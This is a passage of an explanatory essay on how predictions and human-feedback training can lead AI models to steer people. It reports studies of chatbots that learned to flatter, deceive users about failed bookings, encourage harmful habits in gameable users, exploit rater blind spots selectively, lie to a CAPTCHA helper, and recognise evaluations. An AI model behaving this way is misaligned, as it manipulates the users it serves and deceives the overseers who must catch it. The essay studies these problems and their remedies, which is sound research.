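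How much the forecaster exaggerates depends on how much influence it has. The table varies the slope, which was 0.5 in the example, and keeps the self-consistent forecast at 0.6.

| Slope (influence of the forecast) | Best-scoring announcement | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A slope of 0.5 is probably too high for a single number from a chatbot. In the British trial of personal advice, a whole 20-minute session raised the share of people who reported following the advice by only about 16 percentage points. With an influence of that size, the misreporting would be slight, though a small effect repeated across millions of users could still matter.

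### Stable and optimal predictors

Developers usually build one predictor for many people and adjust it as data comes in. The symbol θ stands for the predictor's adjustable numbers, such as a language model's weights. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results once predictor θ is in use. This data describes who the people are and what they go on to do. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

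Let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of predictor θ on data from the distribution D. The *performative risk* of a predictor is its error on the data that it helped to produce:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A predictor θ_S is *stable* if no alternative would have a lower error on the data that θ_S produced, meaning that θ_S minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ. A predictor θ_O is *optimal* if no alternative has a lower performative risk, meaning that θ_O minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)). Developers compare alternatives on the same data when checking for stability, but on the data each alternative would produce when checking for optimality.

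In the worked example, θ is the announced number p, and under D(p) the user keeps to the plan with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. Announcing 0.6 is stable, because 60% of users who hear it keep to the plan and no other forecast fits those outcomes better. Announcing 1 is optimal but not stable, because a developer who saw that only 80% of users had kept to the plan would want to lower the forecast to 0.8.

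Developers who simply retrain on recent data tend to arrive at a stable predictor. Suppose 40% of users kept to such plans before anybody gave them forecasts. The first version of the predictor forecasts 40%, and telling users this raises the true figure to 50%. The next version forecasts 50%, the true figure becomes 55%, and each further round halves the remaining distance to 60%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the general conditions for this, mainly that people's behaviour must not be too sensitive to changes in the predictor.

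They also split performative risk into *learning* and *steering*. Suppose the developers replace a forecast of 0.6 with 1. If users behaved as before, 40% of them would abandon the plan, and the expected error would rise from 0.24 to 0.40. In terms of learning, the change is a mistake. But the new forecast also changes what users do, and this steering lowers the expected error to 0.20.

A developer can't tell from one predictor's records whether it could score better by steering people. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability can be checked on the data from a single predictor, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would behave under all the others. Developers who have only announced a forecast of 0.6 have no record of what people do when they hear 1. To find out, they would have to try other forecasts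 on users or have a good model of how users react.

### Calibrated and useless

The 1954 results showed that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not how to find one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learning algorithm can find such predictors efficiently. Its standard is a strong form of *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Perdomo's version can also require this within many different groups of people.

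The method relies on existing algorithms that forecast one case at a time and update after each outcome. Their accumulated errors stay small even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, and people who react to forecasts can't cause larger errors than such an opponent could. Perdomo runs one of these algorithms on n cases and saves every version of it. The final predictor picks one of these versions at random for each new person. Its calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as if forecasts had no effect on anybody.

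The proof holds even if people's reactions aren't continuous, because the predictor can randomise. In the Covid example, a forecaster could announce slightly more than 50% half the time and slightly less the other half. An outbreak would then occur in half the cases, which matches the average forecast, although each individual forecast would be badly wrong.

Perdomo then shows that a calibrated predictor can explain none of the differences between people and even have the highest performative risk of all the predictors under comparison. Suppose, for example, that users believe a chatbot completely, so their chance of keeping to a plan is whatever it announces (q = p). If it announces 50% to everyone, half of them succeed, and it is perfectly calibrated. Yet its expected squared error is 0.25, the highest possible in this case. Announcing 100% to everyone would give an error of zero, because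 everyone would succeed.

Suppose users would succeed at their plans if an AI system told them they had a 100% chance of success, and fail if it told them 0%. Either forecast, announced to everyone, would be perfectly accurate. Squared error and calibration would rate the two equally, though one helps every user and the other makes every user's plan fail. Developers who care which happens have to build that preference into the objective explicitly, because rewarding accuracy alone doesn't favor either outcome.

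### Scoring rules for forecasters with influence

Squared error is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster scored by it expects its best score only if it reports what it believes. This guarantee of strictly proper rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, so it may not hold when the forecast does.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a case with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast scores better, even though the world only dampens the forecast's effect. If the relation between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 1. The chatbot example belongs to a family of cases that they use in their simulations. Under the logarithmic rule, which punishes confident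 mistakes more severely than squared error does, the chatbot would announce about 0.82 when the true probability was about 0.71, a smaller exaggeration than under squared error.

Across 948 random toy worlds with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10 (the square root of the summed squared differences). For a question with two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make this misreporting as small as one likes, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the penalties then have to vary enormously, so that an error near 67% might be penalized far more than the same error near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the misreporting arbitrarily small.

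Auditing the forecaster helps somewhat. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the announced and the honest forecast. In the worked example, a penalty of (p − 0.6)² lowers the best announcement from 1 to 0.65. A larger penalty brings it closer to the honest forecast of 0.6, but it never reaches it. Chan notes that such an audit assumes some knowledge of the right answer, and that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

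Conditional forecasts create a separate incentive to steer the user toward the option whose outcome is easier to predict. Suppose she asks the chatbot which of two ways of finding a new job is more likely to work. Contacting former colleagues has a 50% chance and answering advertisements has a 25% chance. (The probabilities come from an example by Othman and Sandholm that several of these papers use.) If the chatbot is honest, she contacts her colleagues, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If it says that contacting them has only a 20% chance of working, she answers advertisements instead. Its forecast for advertisements is correct, and its expected squared error falls to about 0.19 because that outcome is easier to predict. Nobody discovers that the other forecast was false, because she never contacts her colleagues.

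*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) solves this by having two forecasters compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's. The user compares the options using the more favourable forecast for each, and picks the best. If one forecaster claims 20% for the colleagues and the other honestly announces 50%, she still contacts her colleagues, and the first forecaster's squared error is 0.09 worse than its rival's. A forecaster gains nothing by steering her towards an easier question, because the question is equally easy for its rival. Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring leads her to choose the best option and keeps the forecasts for that option honest.

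The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. In a toy experiment with eight possible actions, Hudson deliberately rewarded predictors for influence during training. Predictors with an ordinary objective became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results levelled off. With zero-sum training, accuracy and results kept improving.

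Boeken and colleagues instead remove the unpredictability from the score and keep only the gap, (p − q)². A single user's behaviour doesn't reveal q, so the developer has to give the same forecast to several similar people. If the chatbot announces 100% to 100 users and 80 keep to the plan, the estimated gap is

(0.8 − 1)² − (0.8 × 0.2)/99 ≈ 0.038,

where the subtraction corrects for chance variation. If it announces 60%, the score averages zero, which is the best possible. This makes honesty pay in the worked example. It doesn't help to choose between fixed points, though, because each of the three forecasts in the bank example also has a gap of zero.

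### Ignoring, modelling and exploiting influence

Predictors with equal influence on outcomes can handle that influence in very different ways. A predictor *ignores* its influence if it fits its data as though its forecasts did not affect outcomes. It *models* its influence if it represents how the outcome depends on its forecast, which may help it find the forecast that will be right. It *exploits* its influence if it picks the forecast whose consequences give it the best score.

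| Predictor in the worked example | Announces | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence, first version | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Ignores its influence, after much retraining | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Models its influence and reports honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Exploits its influence | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

Two quite different predictors both output 0.6, so we can't tell from the number alone whether a predictor represents its own effect. If the developers decided to keep the forecast secret, the predictor that models its influence should output 0.4, the figure for users who hear no forecast, while the one that doesn't model it would still output 0.6.

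Only the predictor that models its influence clearly makes an own-effect prediction. Exploitation doesn't strictly require one. Suppose a company tests twenty chatbots and keeps the one whose forecasts have the lowest error. A chatbot that tells everyone they are certain to succeed, purely out of habit, could win because users respond to its confidence. Hudson lists such selection among four ways in which exploitation could arise without anyone intending it. Another is that a predictor learns to search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. It might also learn from historical records to aim for accuracy, and then find itself in use where it knows that its forecasts affect people. That last route depends on situational awareness, since the predictor has to realise that its present circumstances differ from its training. (Hudson's fourth route is simply that developers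 may come to train powerful models by some other method.)

Pretraining doesn't directly reward a language model for exploiting its influence, because the text already exists and no prediction can change the next word. Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that, under suitable conditions, training leads to fixed points if each update treats the outcomes as given. Training on human approval is different because a person's reaction to the model's output is the reward. The concern that forecasters might exploit their influence rests so far on proofs and toy simulations, and none of these papers documents a chatbot doing so.

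### When later behaviour stops being a test

Suppose a chatbot judges from a user's messages that she is becoming isolated, and six months later a researcher checks whether it was right. The outcome the researcher checks against is called the *criterion*. Kim (2026), in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, points out that this check assumes the criterion came about independently of the prediction. If the chatbot acted on its judgement, that assumption may be false. Kim calls this problem *post-deployment criterion endogeneity*.

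In Kim's main example, a system correctly predicts that someone is at high risk of withdrawing from other people and provides help that works. The person becomes more sociable, so an ordinary evaluation counts the prediction as a mistake. In the opposite case, the system predicts withdrawal, then steers the person away from unfamiliar activities and towards a narrower set of recommendations, and its prediction looks accurate when the person becomes isolated.

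In an invented example, a chatbot correctly predicts that 1,000 users each have a 60% risk of withdrawal, and its advice then halves that risk. About 300 withdraw, so the forecast looks twice too high. A second chatbot predicts the same 60% risk for 1,000 users whose risk was 30% before its advice, and its gloomy advice doubles that risk. About 600 withdraw, so the forecast looks perfect. A developer who chose between the chatbots on accuracy would release the second, which misjudged its users' risk and harmed them.

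Kim argues that a user's agreement with a chatbot's judgement of her can't, on its own, show whether the judgement changed her. If a chatbot tells her that she is anxious and she later describes herself as anxious, it may have detected her anxiety, caused it, or taught her a word for a feeling that hasn't changed. The judgement can also reach her through other people, Kim adds. For instance, a therapist who has read the chatbot's assessment can no longer check it independently. Kim doesn't claim that every judgement changes the person, and the essay reports no measurements of how often any of this happens.

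More data of the same kind won't remove the ambiguity, for a reason that Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) set out in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. If a predictor always gives the same forecast to people with the same characteristics, its records contain nobody with those characteristics who received a different one. Suppose every user like the woman with the bad manager hears 60%, and 60% of them keep to their plans. At least three accounts fit these records perfectly:

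- q = 0.6, so the forecast has no effect;
- q = 0.3 + 0.5p, so it has a moderate effect;
- q = p, so users do whatever they hear.

If the chatbot began to announce 90% instead of 60%, the results would help to choose between these accounts, which predict that 60%, 75% and 90% of users, respectively, would then keep to their plans. Data from a million more users who all heard 60% wouldn't help.

The forecasts therefore have to vary for reasons unrelated to the user, and the developer has to record which forecast each person received. Developers can randomise forecasts deliberately, but some systems produce useful variation by accident. For example, when a program sorts people into "high risk" and "low risk", people just above and just below the cut-off are almost identical but receive different labels. If their later behaviour differs sharply, the label is probably the cause.

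A chatbot's existing users may also respond to its predictions differently from other people. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study predictions that affect both the people in a developer's sample and the wider population. In the worst case for the developer, people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population defies them. For example, loyal users who trust a chatbot's encouragement might keep to their plans as it predicted, while newcomers who find the same encouragement patronising might abandon theirs. Judged by its record with loyal users, the chatbot would then look most reliable just before its predictions failed for newcomers.

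## When people's predicted reactions shape training

If developers score a forecaster on its accuracy, it can sometimes raise its score by influencing the people it makes forecasts about. Chatbots influence their scores more directly, because developers train them largely on approval, and a person's approval is a reaction to what the chatbot has just written. It is less obvious whether a model has to predict people's reactions in order to benefit from them.

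### From a choice to a training signal

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human feedback to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. People compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips. A reward model learned from their choices while a training algorithm adjusted the *policy*, the network that decides what to do, to earn higher scores from the reward model. Chatbot developers later built on this method.

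If the reward model scores one clip 2 and the other 1, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73%. Its penalty is −log of the probability it gave the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 if she picks the first clip and 1.31 if she picks the second. In practice, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

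People judge very little of the behaviour themselves. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, describes how a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices. The choices took less than an hour to make, and in that time the robot gained about 70 hours of simulated experience. For almost all of that experience, its reward was a prediction of what a person would have preferred.

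OpenAI's post includes videos of the game-playing agents beside a bar showing how much the system predicted a human evaluator would approve. That prediction came from the reward model, a separate network from the policy. Users of a finished chatbot talk to the policy, which doesn't necessarily contain any such estimate.

The training signal can go wrong because the reward model mispredicts what people approve of, or because people approve of something that isn't good for them. Ngo and colleagues give an example of the first problem, in which language models often learn to write text that the reward model scores very highly but human raters think is bad. Collecting new comparisons from raters helps, because they mark the strange text down and the reward model learns from that, but not if the raters keep making the same mistake.

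### What the raters couldn't see

The robot claw that only seemed to grasp a ball is an example of the second problem. The evaluators watched two-dimensional video, in which a claw in front of a ball looks much like a claw around it. The reward model correctly learned that they would approve of such clips, even though the claw wasn't holding anything.

OpenAI solved the problem without changing the training algorithm, by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This fix depended on someone noticing the trick and on there being a simple way to make the truth visible. A rater who compares the two drafts about resigning can see that draft A is warm and confident, but no similar aid will show her whether the user will be able to pay rent in three months.

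### Learning from the user's thumb

Paid raters follow guidelines and usually tell the model nothing about themselves. Users also rate responses by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, which costs the developer nothing, and their messages reveal a good deal about them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens if developers train on those clicks, using language models to simulate the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and the researchers collected the conversations rated especially well or badly and trained the chatbot on those ratings.

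The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose developer had already trained it to be safe. In all four settings, it learned to do harmful things within a few rounds:

- when users said they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, it encouraged them;
- when users wanted to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, it told them that the booking had succeeded, or asked whether they really wanted to travel;
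- when users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks;
- when users asked political questions, it agreed with them, however extreme their views.

In these first experiments every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, so it isn't very surprising that the chatbot learned to give them. The researchers then made most of the users in the therapy setting independent-minded people who disliked it when the chatbot encouraged a bad habit. Only 2% remained *gameable*, meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The chatbot learned to encourage bad habits in those 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

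A hypothetical example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose independent users approve of 80% of candid answers and 20% of flattering ones, while gameable users approve of 40% of candid answers and 90% of flattering ones.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Flatters everyone | 21.4% |
| Is candid with everyone | 79.2% |
| Flatters only gameable users | 80.2% |

The last strategy raises average approval by only one percentage point over candour, so a developer who looked at the average might not notice it. But among gameable users it raises approval by 50 points, and the training algorithm updates the chatbot on their conversations too. Feedback from the other 98% of users doesn't discourage this behaviour, because the chatbot behaves well with them.

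To target users like this, the chatbot has to use clues in their messages to tell them apart, which is a form of user awareness. But it doesn't need to predict whether a particular user will click thumbs up. In the simulations, users' traits correlated with their feedback, so a chatbot that had learned to encourage users who sound dependent would act just like one that predicted each user's reaction.

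Williams and colleagues looked for an answer in the chatbot's visible reasoning, which they hadn't used in training. With gameable users, the chatbot often wrote that it should manipulate or deceive them for their own good, which looks like aiming at an effect. But it nearly always found some justification for the behaviour that training had rewarded, even if it had to misread the conversation. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning in people, and they don't conclude that the written reasons caused the answers.

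The researchers' attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to catch.

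The study's main weakness is that its thumbs-up ratings came from a language model rather than real users. The researchers acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic, but argue that a small number of real users who responded this way would be enough to cause the problem. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about answers to factual and coding questions. That experiment is evidence that training on real people's approval can reward deception, but not that a chatbot will single out vulnerable users.

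### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It began restoring the older version on 28 April because the update was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

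The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and believes that this one, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. An addition like this can change a model's behaviour quite suddenly. Imagine that the main signal scores draft B 0.2 points above draft A, that users' thumbs score draft A 0.5 points above draft B, and that the thumbs make up a share w of the total reward. Draft A wins if

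0.5w > 0.2(1 − w),

which is true once w exceeds about 29%. At 25% training favours the careful draft, and at 35% it favours the flattering one.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small trial with real users also went well. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because users liked it. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. A model that has learned to win thumbs up will look better on a test that counts them.

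The episode provides better evidence than a simulation does that user feedback can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't report the effect of changing only the thumbs signal. Its account also doesn't suggest that GPT-4o predicted anyone's reaction. Training made highly rated answers more likely, and agreeable answers tend to get high ratings, so selection is enough to explain what happened. OpenAI also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory gives a model more clues about the user, and the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment used such clues to identify gameable users.

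### Exploiting errors selectively

A model that does predict its supervisors' reactions could cause a different kind of trouble. Exploiting a flaw in the reward is called *reward hacking*, and Ngo and colleagues describe a version that they call *situationally-aware reward hacking*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human feedback rewards some behaviour that people wouldn't want if they understood it.
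2. Training finds and reinforces some of that behaviour.
3. Knowing how supervisors react helps a model to earn reward, so capable models will learn it and use it.
4. Such a model can behave well most of the time and exploit its supervisors' errors only when it predicts that they won't notice.
5. When supervisors punish what they do notice, the model learns which kinds of misbehaviour escape them.

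The fourth step matters because selective cheating can pay when indiscriminate cheating doesn't. Say that a model gains 1 point if it gets away with a false claim and loses 5 if a rater catches it. Raters catch 5% of false claims in long technical answers and 55% in short ones, and the two types of answer are equally common. A model that makes false claims everywhere gets caught 30% of the time and loses an average of 0.8 points per claim, so training will discourage it. A model that makes them only in long answers gains

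0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.7 points

per claim. The raters' average catch rate would look like an adequate deterrent, but this model avoids most of it.

There is good evidence for the first two steps, including the claw and the GPT-4o update. (How much of language models' sycophancy comes from this stage of training is less certain, as Williams and colleagues point out, because their pretraining text contains plenty of flattery.)

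The third step has partial support. Models can predict people's reactions to some extent, and Ngo and colleagues found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of difficult questions about topics such as its own design and training. Another early version of GPT-4 used such knowledge when it needed a person's help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then told the person that it had a visual impairment. Its reasoning included an expected reaction, and the lie that followed fit that expectation. But this was one anecdote from a test, and the person wasn't rating the model, so it doesn't show that training on approval teaches models to reason about their raters.

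The evidence for the fourth step consists of precursors. The digital organisms that behaved well only during evaluations did so without knowing anything about researchers. The chatbot that flattered only gameable users chose people who would reward it, but nothing suggests that it estimated the risk of getting caught. Ngo and colleagues also cite models that picked a wrong answer because of an obvious pattern in the prompt, such as every previous correct answer being "A", then gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Giving such reasons could help a model deceive a supervisor, but these models need not have had a supervisor in mind.

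The fifth step has more support than one might expect. When Williams and colleagues filtered out lies about bookings, the chatbot learned a subtler way to avoid a thumbs down, which largely fits the argument. Again, selection would be enough to explain this, since the filter removed one rewarded behaviour and left another.

The combination, in which a model works out what its supervisors will miss and cheats only there, remains conjecture. Trial and error could teach a model to make false claims in long answers even if it didn't know that raters skim them. A model that understood raters wouldn't need the practice. If it read that the developer had started using raters who don't know any chemistry, it might exploit that at once, and supervisors would have no earlier, clumsier attempts to learn from. This would be easier still for a model that could tell whether anyone was checking at all,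 and there is separate evidence for that ability.

### Letting raters see the consequences

If raters approve of bad advice because they can't see its consequences, one remedy is to show them the consequences before they rate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated shopping advice in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and can learn about three options only by asking a chatbot. In ordinary training, the customer rates the chatbot when the conversation ends. In RLHS, the customer first decides what to buy, a language model simulates the result, and then the customer rates the chatbot.

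With ordinary feedback, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their purchases fell. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight told the truth.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements. Buyers could return the product. True value ranged from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, with 0 for buying nothing.

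| | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost equal ratings at the end of the conversation, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that served customers better.

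The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. An ordinary rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise her expectations by exaggerating. The simulator can forecast how a given television will turn out without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to mislead it. But the simulator's mistakes will still affect what the chatbot learns. If the simulator wrongly assumed that people who resign find a better job within a month, training would favour draft A, and the forecast would seem to support the draft's flattery.

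Shopping is also an unusually easy case, because the simulator can check a table of every product's features to see whether the customer got what she wanted, and no such table exists for resignations. Liang and colleagues warn that a simple simulation may not capture long, complicated chains of consequences. On a general test of sycophancy, where lower is better, their shopping chatbot scored 0.667, slightly better than the 0.685 it scored before training and the 0.700 it scored after training on ordinary feedback.

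### Rewarding the whole conversation

Another remedy is to reward an answer for what happens later in the conversation. OpenAI's first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had proposed a way to look further ahead. For each possible answer, their method simulates how the conversation might continue with a user played by GPT-4o-mini. It then scores the whole conversation:

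score = task success − penalty for length + engagement.

The answer's reward is its average score over the simulated continuations. The difference between two drafts' rewards estimates how differently the conversation would go after each one, which is the kind of comparison a model would make to predict its own effects. But here the simulator makes the comparison during training, and the finished model may have learned only that asking questions increases reward.

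In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original Llama model. People don't always prefer agreement. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while people praised CollabLLM for asking them questions they hadn't thought of.

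On a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it also became less likely to answer clear questions directly, doing so only 72% of the time, down from 90%. Because simulating conversations takes a lot of computation, Wu and colleagues looked only a few turns ahead and recommended two. That may be enough to find out what tone someone wants in an essay. But the woman who resigned might well still be thanking the chatbot for draft A two turns later, so the simulation wouldn't reveal what happened to her.

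A chatbot could also raise its engagement score, which another language model awards, by keeping people talking whether or not they benefit. The length penalty limits this but doesn't remove it. The reward also depends on how realistic the simulated user is, and some simulated listeners give in to a persuader that just repeats itself.

Training of this kind may also make a model better at anticipating users. Shekkizhar and colleagues used the CollabLLM method to make a small Qwen model more likely to write user messages that react to the assistant. Their result doesn't show that the model uses predictions of users' reactions when it answers, but a developer who adopts the method to make a chatbot less short-sighted may also give it more of the ability that worries Ngo and colleagues.

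### Approval without outcomes

A model rewarded for later results can use its early actions to make its later ones look good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *MONA* with a model that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that trivial code would pass and bad programs would earn a high measured reward.

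MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, removes the link between the steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase

reward now + expected later rewards,

while MONA adjusts it to increase

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The overseer approves an action if she expects it to be useful later, and she has to decide this without seeing how the action turned out. In the programming experiment, the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, according to a separate set of high-quality tests.

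In a long conversation, a chatbot might suggest to the woman with the bad manager that her friends don't understand her. If she then came to rely on the chatbot and rated its later answers more highly, ordinary training over the whole conversation could reinforce the suggestion. Under MONA, the reward for the suggestion would depend only on an overseer's judgment of it at the time, not on her later ratings, and most overseers would presumably think it was a bad idea.

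This protection works even if the model can accurately predict its influence. For example, it might predict that isolating the user would win it better ratings next week, but training would still give it no incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues prove formally that training creates no such incentive, but add that a model could still pursue such a plan if it had acquired the tendency in some other way.

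MONA can't solve ordinary sycophancy, as its developers say, because flattery works in a single step. Draft A needs only one message to win approval, and the model still has an incentive to convince the overseer that an action will turn out well. MONA also limits performance. A model that learns only what its overseers can foresee won't learn plans they don't understand, whether harmful or brilliant. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of the day, arguing that the risks were still limited. They intended it for systems with strongly superhuman abilities.

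MONA also conflicts with an obvious way to improve overseers' judgement: letting them learn how the advice turned out. Farquhar and colleagues found that if approval depends on actual outcomes, models can again learn to cheat over several steps. Simulated consequences, like those in RLHS, might avoid this because overseers could consult them before anything happens, but their approval would then be only as reliable as the simulator's forecast of what the user will do.

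## How models recognise and respond to those observing them

Human feedback shapes how a model behaves when its overseers are looking. Whether it behaves the same way at other times depends partly on whether it can tell the difference. Suppose the message about the bad manager arrives again, word for word, but this time an evaluator has typed it to test for sycophancy. The model might draw four conclusions:

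- *test*: this is an evaluation and not ordinary use;
- *reader*: the person who will read the answer is a safety researcher;
- *verdict*: she dislikes flattery, so she will mark draft A down and draft B up;
- *consequence*: if she often marks the model down, its developer will retrain it before release.

Researchers call a model's recognition of a test *evaluation awareness*, and its inference about who is reading *user awareness*. Both are conclusions about the model's circumstances, which are the same whichever response it sends. Only its predictions of the verdict and the consequence are predictions of its own effects, because they concern what people will do in response to its output.

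They do affect the predictions, though. Let t be the probability, by the model's estimate, that its reader is an evaluator. The chance that the reader will approve of draft d is then

P(approve | d) = t × P(approve | evaluator, d) + (1 − t) × P(approve | user, d).

Suppose a model predicts that 90% of users would approve of a flattering draft and 50% would approve of a careful one, while 20% of evaluators would approve of the flattering draft and 80% would approve of the careful one. If t is the probability that the reader is an evaluator, the flattering draft has the higher predicted approval as long as t is below 40%. A model that chose the draft with the higher predicted approval would flatter at t = 30% and send the careful answer at t = 50%. A small clue, such as a suspiciously tidy message, could therefore change its answer even though its beliefs about what users and evaluators approve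 of stayed the same.

But a model can also respond to a test without predicting anything, as the digital organisms did. Most research so far measures whether models recognise tests, and some measures whether their behaviour changes, but neither kind of measurement establishes that a model has predicted a verdict.

### Telling a test from ordinary use

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. Some were chats, and others recorded a model carrying out a task with tools, usually programming. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the requester wanted a useful result or to assess the model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

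The researchers summarised the scores with a measure called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one evaluation transcript and one ordinary transcript at random. Then

AUROC = P(the evaluation scores higher) + ½ × P(they tie).

Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Among the closed models, the newest in each family scored highest.

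Li and colleagues preferred AUROC to the percentage of correct answers because a question that mentions evaluations may lead a model to give everything a higher score for being a test. Suppose it scores a test at 1.0 and an ordinary chat at 0.6. If anything above 0.5 counts as a test, the model gets the chat wrong, even though it ranked the two correctly. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so raising every score equally wouldn't affect it. But the question might raise scores more for ambiguous chats than for obvious tests, and that could affect AUROC.

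Even a model with a high AUROC could be wrong most of the time when it suspects a test. If it flags 80% of tests and 20% of ordinary conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 is a test, then out of 100,000 conversations it would flag 80 tests and 19,980 ordinary ones. Only 0.4% of its flags would be correct. A model that accounted for how rare tests are would estimate the probability of a test at far below the 40% at which it switches drafts. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models account for this.

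Models that appear to recognise a test may partly be recognising which model wrote the answers. In a separate comparison, all six models tested rated ordinary conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those with the other models. The identity of the model in the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The problem persisted when another model rewrote the most recent messages, so Li and colleagues recommend taking the ordinary transcripts from the same model family as the model under test.

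Recognising a benchmark also doesn't establish what the requester wants. On two sets of realistic programming and professional tasks, GPT-5.4 nearly always answered that the transcripts came from an evaluation when asked about their origin, but almost never when asked about the motivation behind them. It apparently recognised the material as a benchmark but took the request to have a practical purpose.

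Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. They also have to assume that models answer honestly. Micah Carroll, who worked on tests that OpenAI built from real conversations, thinks direct questions probably overstate awareness by a lot. When he and his colleagues read the models' visible reasoning instead, they found mentions of a test in fewer than 0.01% of cases in production conditions. He acknowledges that this isn't conclusive either, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

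### Recognition inside the model

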